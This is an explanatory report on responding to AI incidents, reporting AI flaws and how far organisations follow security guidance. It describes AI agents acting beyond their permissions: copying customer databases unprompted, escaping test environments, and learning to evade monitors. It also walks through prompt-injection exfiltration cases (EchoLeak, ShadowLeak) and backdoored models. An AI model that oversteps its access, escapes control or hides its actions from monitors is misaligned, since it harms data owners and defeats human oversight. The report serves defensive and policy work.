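After an incident, developers should check that the strengthened safeguards would have caught it, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions to see whether the monitor now recognises that sequence. Developers can't tell from a replay what the agent will try once that route is closed, because it may act differently on the next run.

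"Training-safe recovery" is the part of the document with the least precedent in ordinary software. The agencies want recovery procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour behind an incident nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, if developers penalise an agent in training every time a monitor catches it reading a file it shouldn't, the agent might learn to leave the file alone, or it might learn to read the file in a way the monitor misses. The aim is sound, but developers can't easily verify that they have achieved it, because the monitor would detect nothing in either case.

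### One data breach with three possible causes

Suppose the furniture shop's stock agent may read sales figures but not the customer database, although its login happens to work there. At 2.14 one morning, the agent's account copies 40,000 customer records. There are three possible explanations:

- A criminal stole the agent's password and logged in with it.
- A supplier's email contained a hidden instruction to copy the records, and the agent followed it.
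- The shop had asked the agent to forecast demand for sofas, and the agent copied the records unprompted because addresses would improve the forecast.

| | Stolen password | Prompt injection | Agent unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity incident? | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least as a breach of security policy |
| Control incident? | No | No, because an attacker instructed the agent | Yes, if significant |
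| Most relevant advice | Ordinary incident response | Ordinary response, plus limits on what untrusted text can trigger | Ordinary response, plus the October practices |
| Reports required by law | Depend on the data, sector and country | The same | The same |
| Voluntary control-incident report to NIST and the NSA | No | No | Yes |

Many legal duties depend little on the cause. Under EU and UK data protection law, for example, an organisation must generally notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The duty covers accidental as well as unlawful access. The shop might therefore have to report the breach before it knew which of the three explanations was true.

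Finding the cause may take much longer than 72 hours. The access log shows the same agent account, time and number of records whatever the cause. The login's location might reveal a stolen password, unless the criminal had also taken over the agent's computer. A hidden instruction might still be in the agent's inbox, but one on a web page could soon be gone. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a NIST workshop on AI incidents also warned that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident, because the same conditions can produce different outputs.

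A wrong guess about the cause can make things worse. If the shop assumes someone stole a password, and so changes it and restarts the agent, an agent that acted on its own may copy the records again that night. If the shop instead blames the agent and shuts it down, a criminal who also has an employee's password is still inside the network.

The shop should first take the steps that suit all three explanations: stop the agent, revoke its credentials, preserve the logs and the inbox, and look for other accounts that behaved the same way. It can determine the cause later, before deciding whether to let the agent run again. Stopping the agent will disrupt the shop's work if the shop depends on it. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations unable to see how far an AI incident extends may suspend whole systems unnecessarily.

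Excluding prompt injection makes more sense for classifying an incident in the final report than as a test for responders. The developer eventually needs to know whether to keep hostile text away from the model or to change how the model behaves without it. But an incident can have both causes, for example if an injected instruction asks for one customer's address and the agent copies all of them without being told to. NIST may make a similar distinction in its general advice on incident response, since MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering separate parts for cybersecurity incidents and unintended actions.

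### Criticisms of the practices

Ariel Parnes made the most direct criticism on 3 December. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the NIST document is mainly for the companies running the agents, not the organisations those agents break into. Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells cloud incident response, so he stands to gain if potential victims spend more on preparation.

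The Hugging Face case supports his argument. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI linked its own agents to it, so Hugging Face had to start responding without knowing that the attackers were agents being tested. Practice 8 would have helped only after OpenAI made that link.

The document advises developers to set up a channel for reports from affected outsiders, and to give victims' response teams timelines and transcripts of what the agents did. Victims can also follow ordinary incident response, most of which works the same way whoever the attacker is, but they have no advice on what to ask the developer for. SANS, which trains security professionals, comes closer with a self-check for organisations on whether their response plan covers a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they would owe their customers.

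Parnes also criticises the monitoring advice for leaving out identity records, which show which account signed in, where, and with what permissions. He is right that the advice omits them, as it lists only the model, the software around it, the host and the network. If an agent finds a valid password for a cloud service that it is allowed to contact, network monitoring will show a permitted connection and host monitoring will show a normal program. The developer might still catch the agent through its recorded reasoning or its tool calls. The company whose service it entered has neither, and may have only the sign-in record. The omission therefore matters more to the victim than to the developer, who loses one of several safeguards.

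An expert at BeyondTrust reached nearly the opposite conclusion, calling identity the strongest part of the document even though the word seldom appears in it. The argument appeared in a BleepingComputer article sponsored by BeyondTrust and summarised by Lebanon24. The company has a commercial interest in this view, since its *The Most Powerful Actor on the Endpoint Is No Longer Human* (2026) announces a product for controlling agents' privileges.

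The two critics are mostly looking at different parts of the document. The monitoring list omits identity, but the advice on least privilege and on revoking credentials includes it, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the document also refers to the guidance on protecting identity tokens. NIST also covers agent identity separately, in the 27 August post that @IT described and in its ten principles of 27 October. Still, a reference to sign-in records would have been easy to add to practice 3.

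BeyondTrust's expert also identifies a limit to revoking credentials. In October, the coding-agent company OpenCode warned some users of its hosted service that their access keys for outside AI providers had been exposed. The exposure affected 1.4% of users, and some reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the company that issued a key could cancel it, at the account holder's request, and the account holder might not know about the leak. The operator of an agent that collects other people's keys can't cancel them, so it has to warn the owners quickly.

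Other critics, Johnson reports, complain that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, as outside investigators, instead of established incident response firms. The October practices call for independent auditors but don't settle this dispute. An incident like the one at Hugging Face needs both METR's expertise in how agents behave and a response firm's skill at tracing an intruder through a network.

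Finally, the practices are voluntary. Companies' disclosures before October give some idea of what happens without binding rules. The security company Manifold listed 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators didn't intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full explanation of the root cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version.

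Manifold, which sells AI security, can't count incidents that companies kept to themselves, so the real record is probably worse. The incidents in its ledger all predate the October document, so they can't show whether companies are ignoring it. The standard in Practice 10 is publication "as early as feasible", and a company could claim that 70 days meets it. A Senate bill mentioned in The Vanguard USA would set a firm 72-hour limit for reporting security incidents, but only for large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon.

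## Do vulnerability reporting and incident response work for AI flaws?

When AI agents broke out of their test environments in summer 2026, companies had no established routine for disclosing what had happened. Ordinary software flaws have had one since 1999, when the CVE catalogue began. A researcher who finds the SQL injection flaw in the furniture shop's search box privately tells the maker of the shop's software, which reproduces the attack. A numbering authority, often the maker itself, gives the flaw a CVE number, and analysts rate its severity from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The maker then releases a patch and a list of affected versions, and every shop running one of them installs the patch.

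Even ordinary flaws often move through this system slowly. At the July 2025 summit that Hamer and colleagues reported on, a participant from a US agency described numbering authorities that took months to publish a CVE, and waits of years for a patch. By then the maker had sometimes stopped supporting the software.

### When the flaw is in a model

Suppose a researcher finds wording that makes the shop's assistant ignore its rules in 5% of attempts. The model's developer may try the wording 20 times without success and reject a correct report. Checking a fix takes even more attempts. The developer needs 59 failed attacks in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate is below 5%, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1%. A useful report would therefore include the wording, the number of attempts, the date and the model's settings.

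It may also be unclear who should receive the report. The shop wrote the assistant's instructions, a second company built the chat software, and a third trained the model. *No CVE, No Problem*, an article by the security company Zafran, points out that the fault could lie in the model weights, the retrieval of documents, the tools, the dataset or the hosting. If the model's maker isn't a numbering authority, an authority of last resort can assign the CVE. But the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* allow that authority, when short of resources, to skip notifying the maker.

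Some flaws are not limited to one maker's product. CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates disclosure between people who find flaws and the makers of the affected products. In March 2020 it published a vulnerability note about evasion attacks on classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard training method. The flaw affected most of modern machine learning, so nobody could issue a patch for it.

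The versions affected by an AI flaw are hard to list because developers build new models from old ones. If a shop's photo checker is a retrained copy of a public model, the shop can't tell from a version number whether retraining removed the original's flaw. The flaw may also have no complete fix, since more training or a filter may only make an attack less likely to succeed.

### EchoLeak, a flaw that fitted the system

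Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal confidential information from Copilot by sending one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak.

The email contained instructions to the model, written to look like ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the instructions, and put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software automatically contacted that address to load an image, sending the details to the attacker. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack got past a prompt injection filter, a rule that removed links, and a list of approved web domains.

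The disclosure went much as it would for an ordinary software flaw. Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May. The CVE record, CVE-2025-32711, and Aim Security's account came out on 11 June. Customers did not have to install anything, and Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack against them.

The Copilot case fitted the reporting system because the finder had a working demonstration and one company owned the whole product. Some parts of the record fit less well. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists the affected version as "-" and tags Copilot as an exclusively hosted service. Any flaw in a cloud service raises the same problem, whether or not it involves AI. GitLab, a platform for software developers, had a prompt injection flaw that could reveal the contents of private issues. Its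 record in GCVE's *CWE-1427* gives exact version ranges, such as 17.7 up to but not including 17.7.4, so a company that runs its own copy of GitLab can check whether it needs the patch.

EchoLeak has two severity scores. Microsoft gave it 9.3, which is critical, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, which is high. Both gave the same rating, 3.9, for how easy the attack is, but they judged its impact differently:

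| | Microsoft | National Vulnerability Database |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to confidentiality | High | High |
| Harm to integrity | Low | None |
| Does the harm extend beyond the vulnerable component? | Yes | No |
| Calculation | 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3 | 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5 |

CVSS calls the third row "scope". Changing only that answer in the database's assessment would raise its score from 7.5 to 8.6. The answer depends on whether the employee's emails and files count as part of Copilot or as separate systems that Copilot can reach. Both answers are defensible for an assistant that reads everything an employee can, so the two scores differ partly because it is hard to decide what counts as part of an AI system.

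Both scores are also based on the assumption that the attack needs no user interaction. The employee didn't have to click anything, but did have to use Copilot. If Microsoft had counted this as user interaction, its score would have been 8.2.

The catalogue's companion list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), sorts flaws by the kind of mistake behind them. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record kept by Spain's national cyber security institute, lists EchoLeak as command injection. The current record uses a broader class that covers all kinds of injection. CWE also has a class for prompt injection, which includes GitLab's flaw but not EchoLeak, so anyone who searches it for past cases will miss the best-known one. EchoLeak's classification isn't obviously wrong, because CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a copy of the list on a site run by Luxembourg's incident response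 centre, advises that indirect injection and jailbreaks may have a different root cause and belong in other classes.

The record also includes an automated estimate of how likely someone is to exploit the flaw within 30 days. On 16 November 2026 the estimate was about 7%, higher than for roughly 94% of catalogued flaws, although Microsoft had fixed the flaw 18 months earlier. The estimate does not help customers who have nothing to patch.

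### What the fix left behind

Microsoft blocked the route the stolen data took. Reddy and Gujral report that the company began removing certain links and embedded images from outside content, and reportedly gave organisations options to stop Copilot using external messages in some contexts. These changes did not fix the general weakness. Copilot could still read a stranger's email alongside confidential files, and the model could not reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from other text.

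*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar Copilot flaw that was discovered before EchoLeak, in February 2024. It also began with an email but needed the user to click a link, and Microsoft fixed it that July. Another Copilot flaw followed in October 2025. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists the same CVSS score as EchoLeak, 9.3, and the same value for every CVSS metric. The flaw was probably similar to EchoLeak, but its one-line public description mentions only "command injection" and doesn't give the technique.

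The weakness also affects other companies' products. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. Hidden text in an email could make the agent search the user's inbox and send what it found to an attacker's website. Researchers reported it in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The CVE system handled EchoLeak as a product flaw, but a product's record has no obvious place for a weakness that several products share.

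### Flaws that get no number

OpenAI assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its own products. Its policy covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data (OpenAI, 2025). If a customer persuades the shop's AI assistant to write a fraudulent email, that jailbreak probably wouldn't qualify, because it leaks nothing, changes no records and keeps the service running. The policy also covers only problems that outsiders report, so the number of CVEs for OpenAI's products will be lower than the number of flaws it has fixed.

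NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* would exclude models from CVEs more generally. NVIDIA argues that when an attacker uses queries to infer what was in the training data, the model is "behaving as expected", and the fix belongs in the surrounding system, for example in query monitoring. This is reasonable advice about where to put many fixes, but a weaker reason to withhold a CVE number, because EchoLeak received one even though its model also did what such models tend to do. NVIDIA releases its own models, so it would benefit from the rule.

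A backdoored model is a harder case for NVIDIA's position. Suppose someone republishes a popular photo checker after training it to report "damaged" whenever a small red sticker appears in the photo. The fault is in the weights, and any shop that downloaded the model needs a warning.

| | EchoLeak | Jailbreak | Backdoored photo checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone reproduce it? | Yes, from the finder's demonstration | On some attempts | Yes, but only with the sticker |
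| Who can fix it? | Microsoft | The model's developer, in part | Nobody; users have to replace the model |
| What is affected? | A hosted service with no version number | Perhaps several companies' models | The file, and possibly models built from it |
| Would it get a CVE? | It did | Probably not | Uncertain |

The CVE programme's AI working group has drafted a playbook on when to assign CVE numbers to AI flaws, according to minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the programme. The draft covers prompt injection and bugs in the way programs load saved models. The group thought most problems were in applications that use models, not in the models themselves. The known cases fit that view, but the CVE catalogue is a poor test of it because it was designed for products and so will mostly record flaws in products. The AI flaws it does contain are also hard to pick out. For *AI-related Vulnerabilities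 within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) built a system of AI agents to sort the records from 2021 to 2025.

### What governments have set up

US policy has mostly been to use existing channels. CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025, asks companies to voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and explains what CISA may do with it. In June 2025, Executive Order 14306 told the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence to include AI vulnerabilities in their existing processes by 1 November. The order gave companies no new duty to report.

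The AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a new AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Many industries, including banking and health care, already have such centres, where members warn one another about attacks. It is unclear whether the AI centre has opened. According to Rootshell's blog post *Modernizing Vulnerability Sharing for AI Threats* (2026), the security company Palo Alto Networks was still calling for its creation in January 2026. News reports on NIST's plans that November mention a new "community of interest" for AI incidents but no such centre.

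The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, runs a system through which leading AI developers share information about threats. Its director, Chris Meserole, warned in the abstract of his talk at a NIST workshop in May 2026 that people confuse information-sharing, incident reporting and incident response. A single channel is unlikely to serve all three well because they have different purposes. Someone who shares a new jailbreak wants other developers to prepare for it, a company that reports a breach may be meeting a legal duty, and a company responding to a breach needs help immediately.

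### When a flaw becomes an incident

NIST held that workshop to find out whether its advice on incident response still works for AI. In the opening slides, *AI Incident Management* (2026), NIST officials Raunak and Cihon divided AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse or malfunction. For attacks, they borrowed the CISA playbook's definition, which covers anything that unlawfully endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of systems it enables or creates. Prompt injection and data poisoning count as attacks. The fraudulent email would be in the second group, along with invented answers and failures in critical infrastructure.

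NIST published the results on 2 November as Internal Report 8621. According to ExecutiveGov, participants identified gaps at most stages of a response:

- Detection. Tools that watch networks, computers and logins may miss a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. Participants wanted "reasoning-layer telemetry", meaning records of what happens inside the AI system as it works on a task.
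- Containment. Disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that can still use its credentials on other services. Responders may have to withdraw its permissions everywhere.
- Evidence. Model providers, cloud companies and resellers may hold the records that an investigator needs.
- Reporting. Organisations lack common formats for describing an incident and consistent terms for classifying one.

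ShadowLeak illustrates two of these gaps. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers and sent the stolen data from there, so the victim's browser and computers might have recorded nothing. An investigator would have had to ask OpenAI for the records. Participants therefore recommended contracts with audit rights, deadlines for notifying customers, and a commitment to preserve evidence.

Keeping more evidence is risky because prompts and outputs often contain sensitive information. MeriTalk reports that participants recognised this tension. The furniture shop might need a month of conversations to find a malicious instruction, but those conversations would include customers' addresses and complaints, which a thief would also value. The shop could keep the full text briefly and only a record of tool calls for longer, but it would then lose the text of any attack it discovered late.

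Learning from incidents also depends on the quality of the reports. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, compared AI incident records with those in aviation and cybersecurity. According to NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, she found that AI records often lack details about the system and rely on second-hand accounts. She proposed a federal database with mandatory disclosure and a confidential way to submit reports. Sean McGregor, who runs the AI Incident Database, a public collection of thousands of reports, added that isolated incidents provide little evidence of how likely a failure is to recur.

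NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. The current edition, finalised in April 2025 (NIST, 2025), organises its advice around the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework. NIST's bulletin on its report *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists work on evidence, information-sharing, and who is responsible for what among developers, deployers and users. NIST may also revise its guides to log management and threat information-sharing. MeriTalk found no deadlines for any of this work.

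The report collects participants' opinions rather than measurements of how real responses went, and several speakers work for companies that sell incident response or AI security. The gaps it describes are still credible because most follow from how the systems work. For example, an investigator can't read another company's logs, however good the response plan is.

### One system or two?

At the workshop, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services argued that responding to AI incidents "is not a new discipline". He said the same planning cycle applies, though responders need new logs, new ways to contain an agent and help from machine learning engineers. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued that existing plans are not enough, but he would keep the cycle and fix a specific weakness at each stage rather than start again. For example, he wants organisations to capture in advance what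 they would need to reproduce an AI system's behaviour. Saul also wants to rethink every stage, so the two men disagree less than it might seem.

The argument for a separate reporting system rests on the flaws that CVE leaves out. Dziemian and colleagues found that an attack that works on one company's model often works on others. Other developers therefore need to hear about it even if no product gets a CVE number. CERT/CC showed that an existing institution can warn them when it published a vulnerability note in April 2025 on two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies.

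The argument for one system is partly practical, because security teams already have tools and staff that follow the CVE catalogue, and few would monitor a second one as closely. EchoLeak combined a weakness in the model with gaps in ordinary web defences, so with two systems its finder would have had to choose between them before anyone had investigated the cause.

Vulnerability reporting also depends on capacity. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026) records that participants' workloads had risen sharply, that they were spending more effort separating useful reports from noise, and that they found the current demands hard to sustain. CISA, which pays for the programme, is more optimistic. Lindsey Cerkovnik, its branch chief for vulnerability response, said in August that the programme "will find a way to scale", according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program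 eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’*. In April, she had called for AI companies to "be better represented" in the programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*.

Giving every successful jailbreak a number would make the overload worse without helping much. Many would probably be the same few tricks reworded, as in the study that Help Net Security described. An entry would be more useful if it listed the technique, the models tested, the date and the success rate.

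The best arrangement is probably a single place to report flaws, with two kinds of record. Flaws like EchoLeak would keep getting CVE numbers, because someone can fix the product. Weaknesses in models would get a linked record that doesn't list an affected version or a patch. A backdoored model could have both, so that a user's existing tools would warn them to replace the file.

Somebody would still have to decide who may read the second kind of record. Publishing a jailbreak that works on many models gives attackers the technique before all the developers have responded, and the developers may never stop it completely. A members-only centre would avoid that, but the furniture shop wouldn't learn that its assistant was vulnerable.

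## Have organisations followed the earlier guidance?

The furniture shop could follow the agencies' advice in four senses. Its manager may have heard of the 2023 guidelines. Its security policy may cite them. Its developers may have put a recommendation into practice, for example by capping refunds outside the model. And the cap may be effective, meaning it stops an attack that would otherwise have worked. Reaching one level of uptake doesn't guarantee the next, and the shop can skip levels. For example, if an IT contractor set up the cap, the advice can protect the shop even if the manager has never heard of it.

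British figures for an older scheme, Cyber Essentials, show that awareness of guidance can be a poor guide to practice. The scheme certifies that an organisation has basic protections in five areas, including firewalls, access controls and software updates. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official survey for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), found that 17% of businesses had heard of Cyber Essentials and 5% said they adhered to it. But 24%, more than had heard of the scheme, reported having controls in all five areas.

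### Who has heard of the guidance?

For this survey, the research company Ipsos questioned the person most responsible for cyber security at 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone. When asked where they had looked for advice, 27% of businesses mentioned outside consultants or IT providers and only 1% named the NCSC.

People recognise more government schemes when interviewers read them a list. Asked this way, 58% of businesses recognised at least one, up from 38% a year earlier. DSIT had added two codes of practice to the list, which may explain some of the rise, but recognition of three older schemes also rose.

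Some respondents may also claim to have heard of any guidance with a plausible title. Among the smallest businesses, 21% said they had heard of the Software Security Code of Practice, a recent code for companies that develop or sell software, while only 14% said the same of Cyber Essentials, which has existed since 2014.

The list included neither the UK's AI code of practice nor any of the joint documents on AI, so the survey can't show how many businesses know about them. But a large travel company told interviewers that "the government needs to establish a standard [AI] framework", months after the government had published its voluntary AI code. The company may not have known about the code, or may have wanted something stronger.

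Of the 58% of businesses that recognised some government guidance, 38% said they had changed something as a result and 46% said they had done nothing. About 22% of all businesses therefore reported a change. This is a respectable result for voluntary advice, but it includes every kind of change, such as new antivirus software, and depends on people remembering why they made the change.

Because so many businesses rely on consultants, the consultants' knowledge may matter more than their customers'. One contractor familiar with the AI guidelines could apply them for a hundred shops whose managers wouldn't recognise the title. One aim of DSIT's July 2026 research, *Mapping of the AI and software security services market*, was to find out whether security providers know the AI code.

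### Why citations are weak evidence

Governments have drawn on the 2023 guidelines in later official documents. DSIT based its draft code of practice on them, as it explained in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. The UK government published the final code in January 2025 and, according to its *AI cyber security* page, planned to use it as the basis for a global standard. The NSA and its partners also built on the guidelines in their 2024 deployment guidance.

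These references show that officials consider the 2023 text a good foundation. They show little about what anyone else thinks, partly because the same agencies are often involved. The NCSC, for example, led the work on the guidelines and worked with DSIT on the code.

The references aren't independent of one another either. Suppose a chatbot supplier tells the furniture shop that it follows the global standard. That standard is based on the code, which is based on the guidelines. A researcher counting references could find three, even though the supplier may not have changed its software.

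A company policy that cites the guidelines is some evidence that the company follows them, because employees are supposed to act on it. But the policy may describe what the company hopes to do, or cover only one of its products. To check, a researcher would have to compare the policy with the systems the company runs.

techUK, a British trade association for technology companies, published a response to DSIT's consultation that raised this problem early. The response asked how the government would monitor both uptake of the code and its effectiveness. Those need separate measurements, and counting citations provides neither.

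### What organisations say they do

The 2025/2026 breaches survey was the first in its series with a section on AI. In it, 31% of businesses were using, adopting or actively considering AI. Of these, 24% said they had cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks from using AI. Another 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no such plans.

The 24% is probably too low for businesses that already use AI, because the group includes businesses that are only considering it. Just 21% of all businesses had adopted any AI tools. Even if every business with safeguards was already using AI, the share of AI users with safeguards would be 24% × 31 / 21, or about 35%. So at least roughly two-thirds of businesses using AI did not report any specific safeguards.

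An earlier survey had produced a higher figure. IFF Research ran DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* by telephone between 10 January and 13 February 2024, interviewing businesses in selected sectors. Among those using AI, 47% had no specific arrangements for AI-related risks, so at most 53% had some (IFF Research, 2025). The survey also found that 14% had not considered cyber security for AI at all.

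The highest figure comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), which draws on an international survey. It reports that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% in the 2025 edition.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, early 2024 | UK businesses using AI, in selected sectors | Specific arrangements for AI-related risks | At most 53% |
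| DSIT, late 2025 | UK businesses using, adopting or considering AI | Practices or processes to manage risks from using AI | 24% |
| World Economic Forum, 2025 edition | Organisations in many countries | A process to assess AI tools before deployment | 37% |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 edition | Organisations in many countries | A process to assess AI tools before deployment | 64% |

The two DSIT surveys covered different groups and asked about different things, so their results are not good evidence that British practice declined sharply between 2024 and 2025. The 2024 interviews began only six weeks after the 2023 guidelines came out, so they are more useful as a baseline than as a test of whether organisations followed the guidelines.

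Differences in employer size probably explain much of the gap between the British and international figures for 2025. The World Economic Forum calls an employer "small" if it has 1,000 employees or fewer, whereas a business with 250 employees counts as large in British statistics. Bigger organisations do more of almost everything that DSIT measures. For example, 84% of large British businesses had given staff cyber security training in the past year, compared with 14% of the smallest.

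The survey's questions about ordinary security are also relevant, because the agencies based much of their AI advice on ordinary security practice. Only 34% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, 47% used two-factor logins, and 15% had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. A business that has never reviewed those risks is unlikely to ask a model developer where its training data came from.

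Organisations can also follow good practice without citing guidance. A small utilities or production company told DSIT's interviewers that its only AI was a "very restricted" website chatbot, and that using it was "like talking to our website". This is close to the fixed-menu design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend for a shop, but the company attributed the restriction to caution and didn't mention any guidance.

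### What a rise from 37% to 64% shows

The World Economic Forum's figures seem the most encouraging for the agencies. Its charts show yes-or-no answers in both years to whether respondents had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools" before deployment. The share answering yes was 27 percentage points higher in the second year.

A change in who answered could explain part of this, but probably not most of it. Suppose that 80% of large organisations and 30% of small ones had such a process in both years. Large organisations would then have to grow from 14% of the sample to 68% to produce the whole rise:

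- 2025: 0.14 × 80% + 0.86 × 30% = 37%
- 2026: 0.68 × 80% + 0.32 × 30% = 64%

The percentages for large and small organisations are invented, but even with a wide gap between them, the sample would have to change enormously to explain the increase. So more organisations probably have a process than a year earlier, or at least say they do.

Of the 64 organisations that said they had a process, 24 assess a tool only once and 40 review their tools periodically. The 2024 deployment guidance recommends testing again before switching to a new version of a model. At most 40 of the 100 organisations could be doing that, and possibly far fewer, since an annual review would miss most updates to a rented model.

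The answers also don't show what an organisation checks. The furniture shop might ask its chatbot supplier where it stores conversations and whether it trains on them, and then truthfully answer yes to the survey. Many organisations may have a process like this, because data leaks through generative AI were the leading concern in the 2026 survey, at 34%, up from 22% a year earlier. The shop's questions are sensible, but they wouldn't reveal that hidden text in a sofa manual can steer the assistant. The deployment guidance recommends much more, including simulated attacks on the system.

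Organisations can also find a problem in an assessment and go ahead without fixing it. A medium-sized wholesale or retail business told DSIT's interviewers that it had noticed its new customer-management software didn't support multi-factor logins, raised the point, and adopted the software anyway. Similarly, companies at earlier meetings in the summit series that Hamer and colleagues report on said that producing software bills of materials had become a "mere checkmark", with firms doing the minimum.

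An organisation could assess every AI tool it buys while its staff paste contracts into tools it doesn't know about. ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools* describes a National Cybersecurity Alliance and CybSafe poll of 6,500 people in seven countries. Nearly two-thirds used AI tools, and 58% of those users had received no training on the security or privacy risks.

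The rise in checking can't be credited to the guidance without more evidence. Over the same period, organisations saw news reports of AI failures and faced questions from customers, insurers and regulators, any of which could have prompted them to start checking. A more useful survey would record which document each organisation used, what it tested, and whether it had rejected any tool as a result.

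### Interviews with practitioners and scans of the internet

There was demand for this guidance before the agencies published any of it. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed people at 28 organisations. Twenty-five of the organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, and many were looking for guidance.

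Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023) and found that the number of defences an organisation had depended on whether it had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. This makes later surveys harder to interpret, because if attacks on AI systems become more common, organisations will probably add defences whether or not they have read any guidance.

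*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. It concluded that companies, governments and other organisations had "yet to implement systematic, sustainable practices" for AI security. This is an informed judgement, but the project was designed to rank priorities, not to count how many organisations had a given safeguard. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security services, which they disclosed. RAND, a research organisation that employs some of the others, arranged an independent review.

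The experts ranked a central collection of trusted tools, guidance and teaching materials as the most cost-effective of all the proposals, which suggests that organisations cannot easily find and use what already exists. Gekker and colleagues add that even where fixes exist, cost, distribution, integration and a lack of organisational capacity can prevent adoption. Some organisations may therefore not follow guidance they know and agree with.

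Internet scans provide evidence that doesn't rely on organisations' own accounts. In September 2025, Cisco researchers reported finding more than 1,100 publicly accessible servers running Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computers. About a fifth had models ready for strangers to use. The servers' owners weren't following the 2024 deployment guidance, which advised organisations to protect exposed interfaces.

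A scan can't show how typical those owners are, because properly protected servers don't appear in the results. Some of the 1,100 servers may belong to students or hobbyists, whom the agencies weren't addressing, and a few may be decoys that security researchers left open.

### The test failures of summer 2026

Johnson reports that after AI agents escaped from several leading AI developers' test environments, cyber security experts said the environments had lacked both technical controls and outside monitoring, even though such developers should find the guidance easier to follow than most organisations do, because they have money and expert staff.

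Both ideas had appeared in earlier guidance. In the 2023 guidelines, the agencies recommended least privilege, monitoring of a system's behaviour, and access controls during research and development as well as after release. In 2024, the NSA and its partners advised organisations to run models in hardened containers or virtual machines, which separate a program from the rest of a computer, and to use firewalls that allow only listed connections. A developer that had strictly applied this advice to its tests would have blocked or monitored many of the routes out of the test environment.

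But the agencies were mostly trying to keep attackers out, and developers weren't the main audience for the 2024 guidance. A developer could have carefully followed its advice on protecting models from theft and still left a test machine able to connect to the outside world.

The same gap between advice and practice could therefore have several causes, which call for different remedies:

| Possible cause | Evidence from the incidents | Likely remedy |
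|---|---|---|
| Nobody read the guidance | Unlikely for whole companies, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contributed to the 2023 text, but possible for whoever set up a particular test | Training for testing teams and contractors |
| They read it but thought it didn't apply | Plausible, because it was mainly about intruders | Guidance on testing, which US agencies issued in October 2026 |
| They rejected it as too slow or costly | Only internal records could show this | Outside pressure, or cheaper controls |
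| They applied it badly | Fits Anthropic's account of misconfigured evaluations | Independent checks of the set-up before each test |
| They applied it properly, but the agents got past it | Possible where an agent found an unknown flaw | Stronger controls |

More than one of these may be true of the same company. Its security department might have written a sound policy that a testing team under pressure set aside for one experiment. Investigators would need design documents, risk assessments and records of who approved each test to tell which are true, and public accounts of the incidents contain few of these documents.

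The incidents also can't show how common good practice was. The laboratory that disclosed six incidents might have isolated nearly all its tests properly, and the public would have heard only about the exceptions. But a badly isolated test causes no incident if the agent never tries to leave.

### Audits of the public sector

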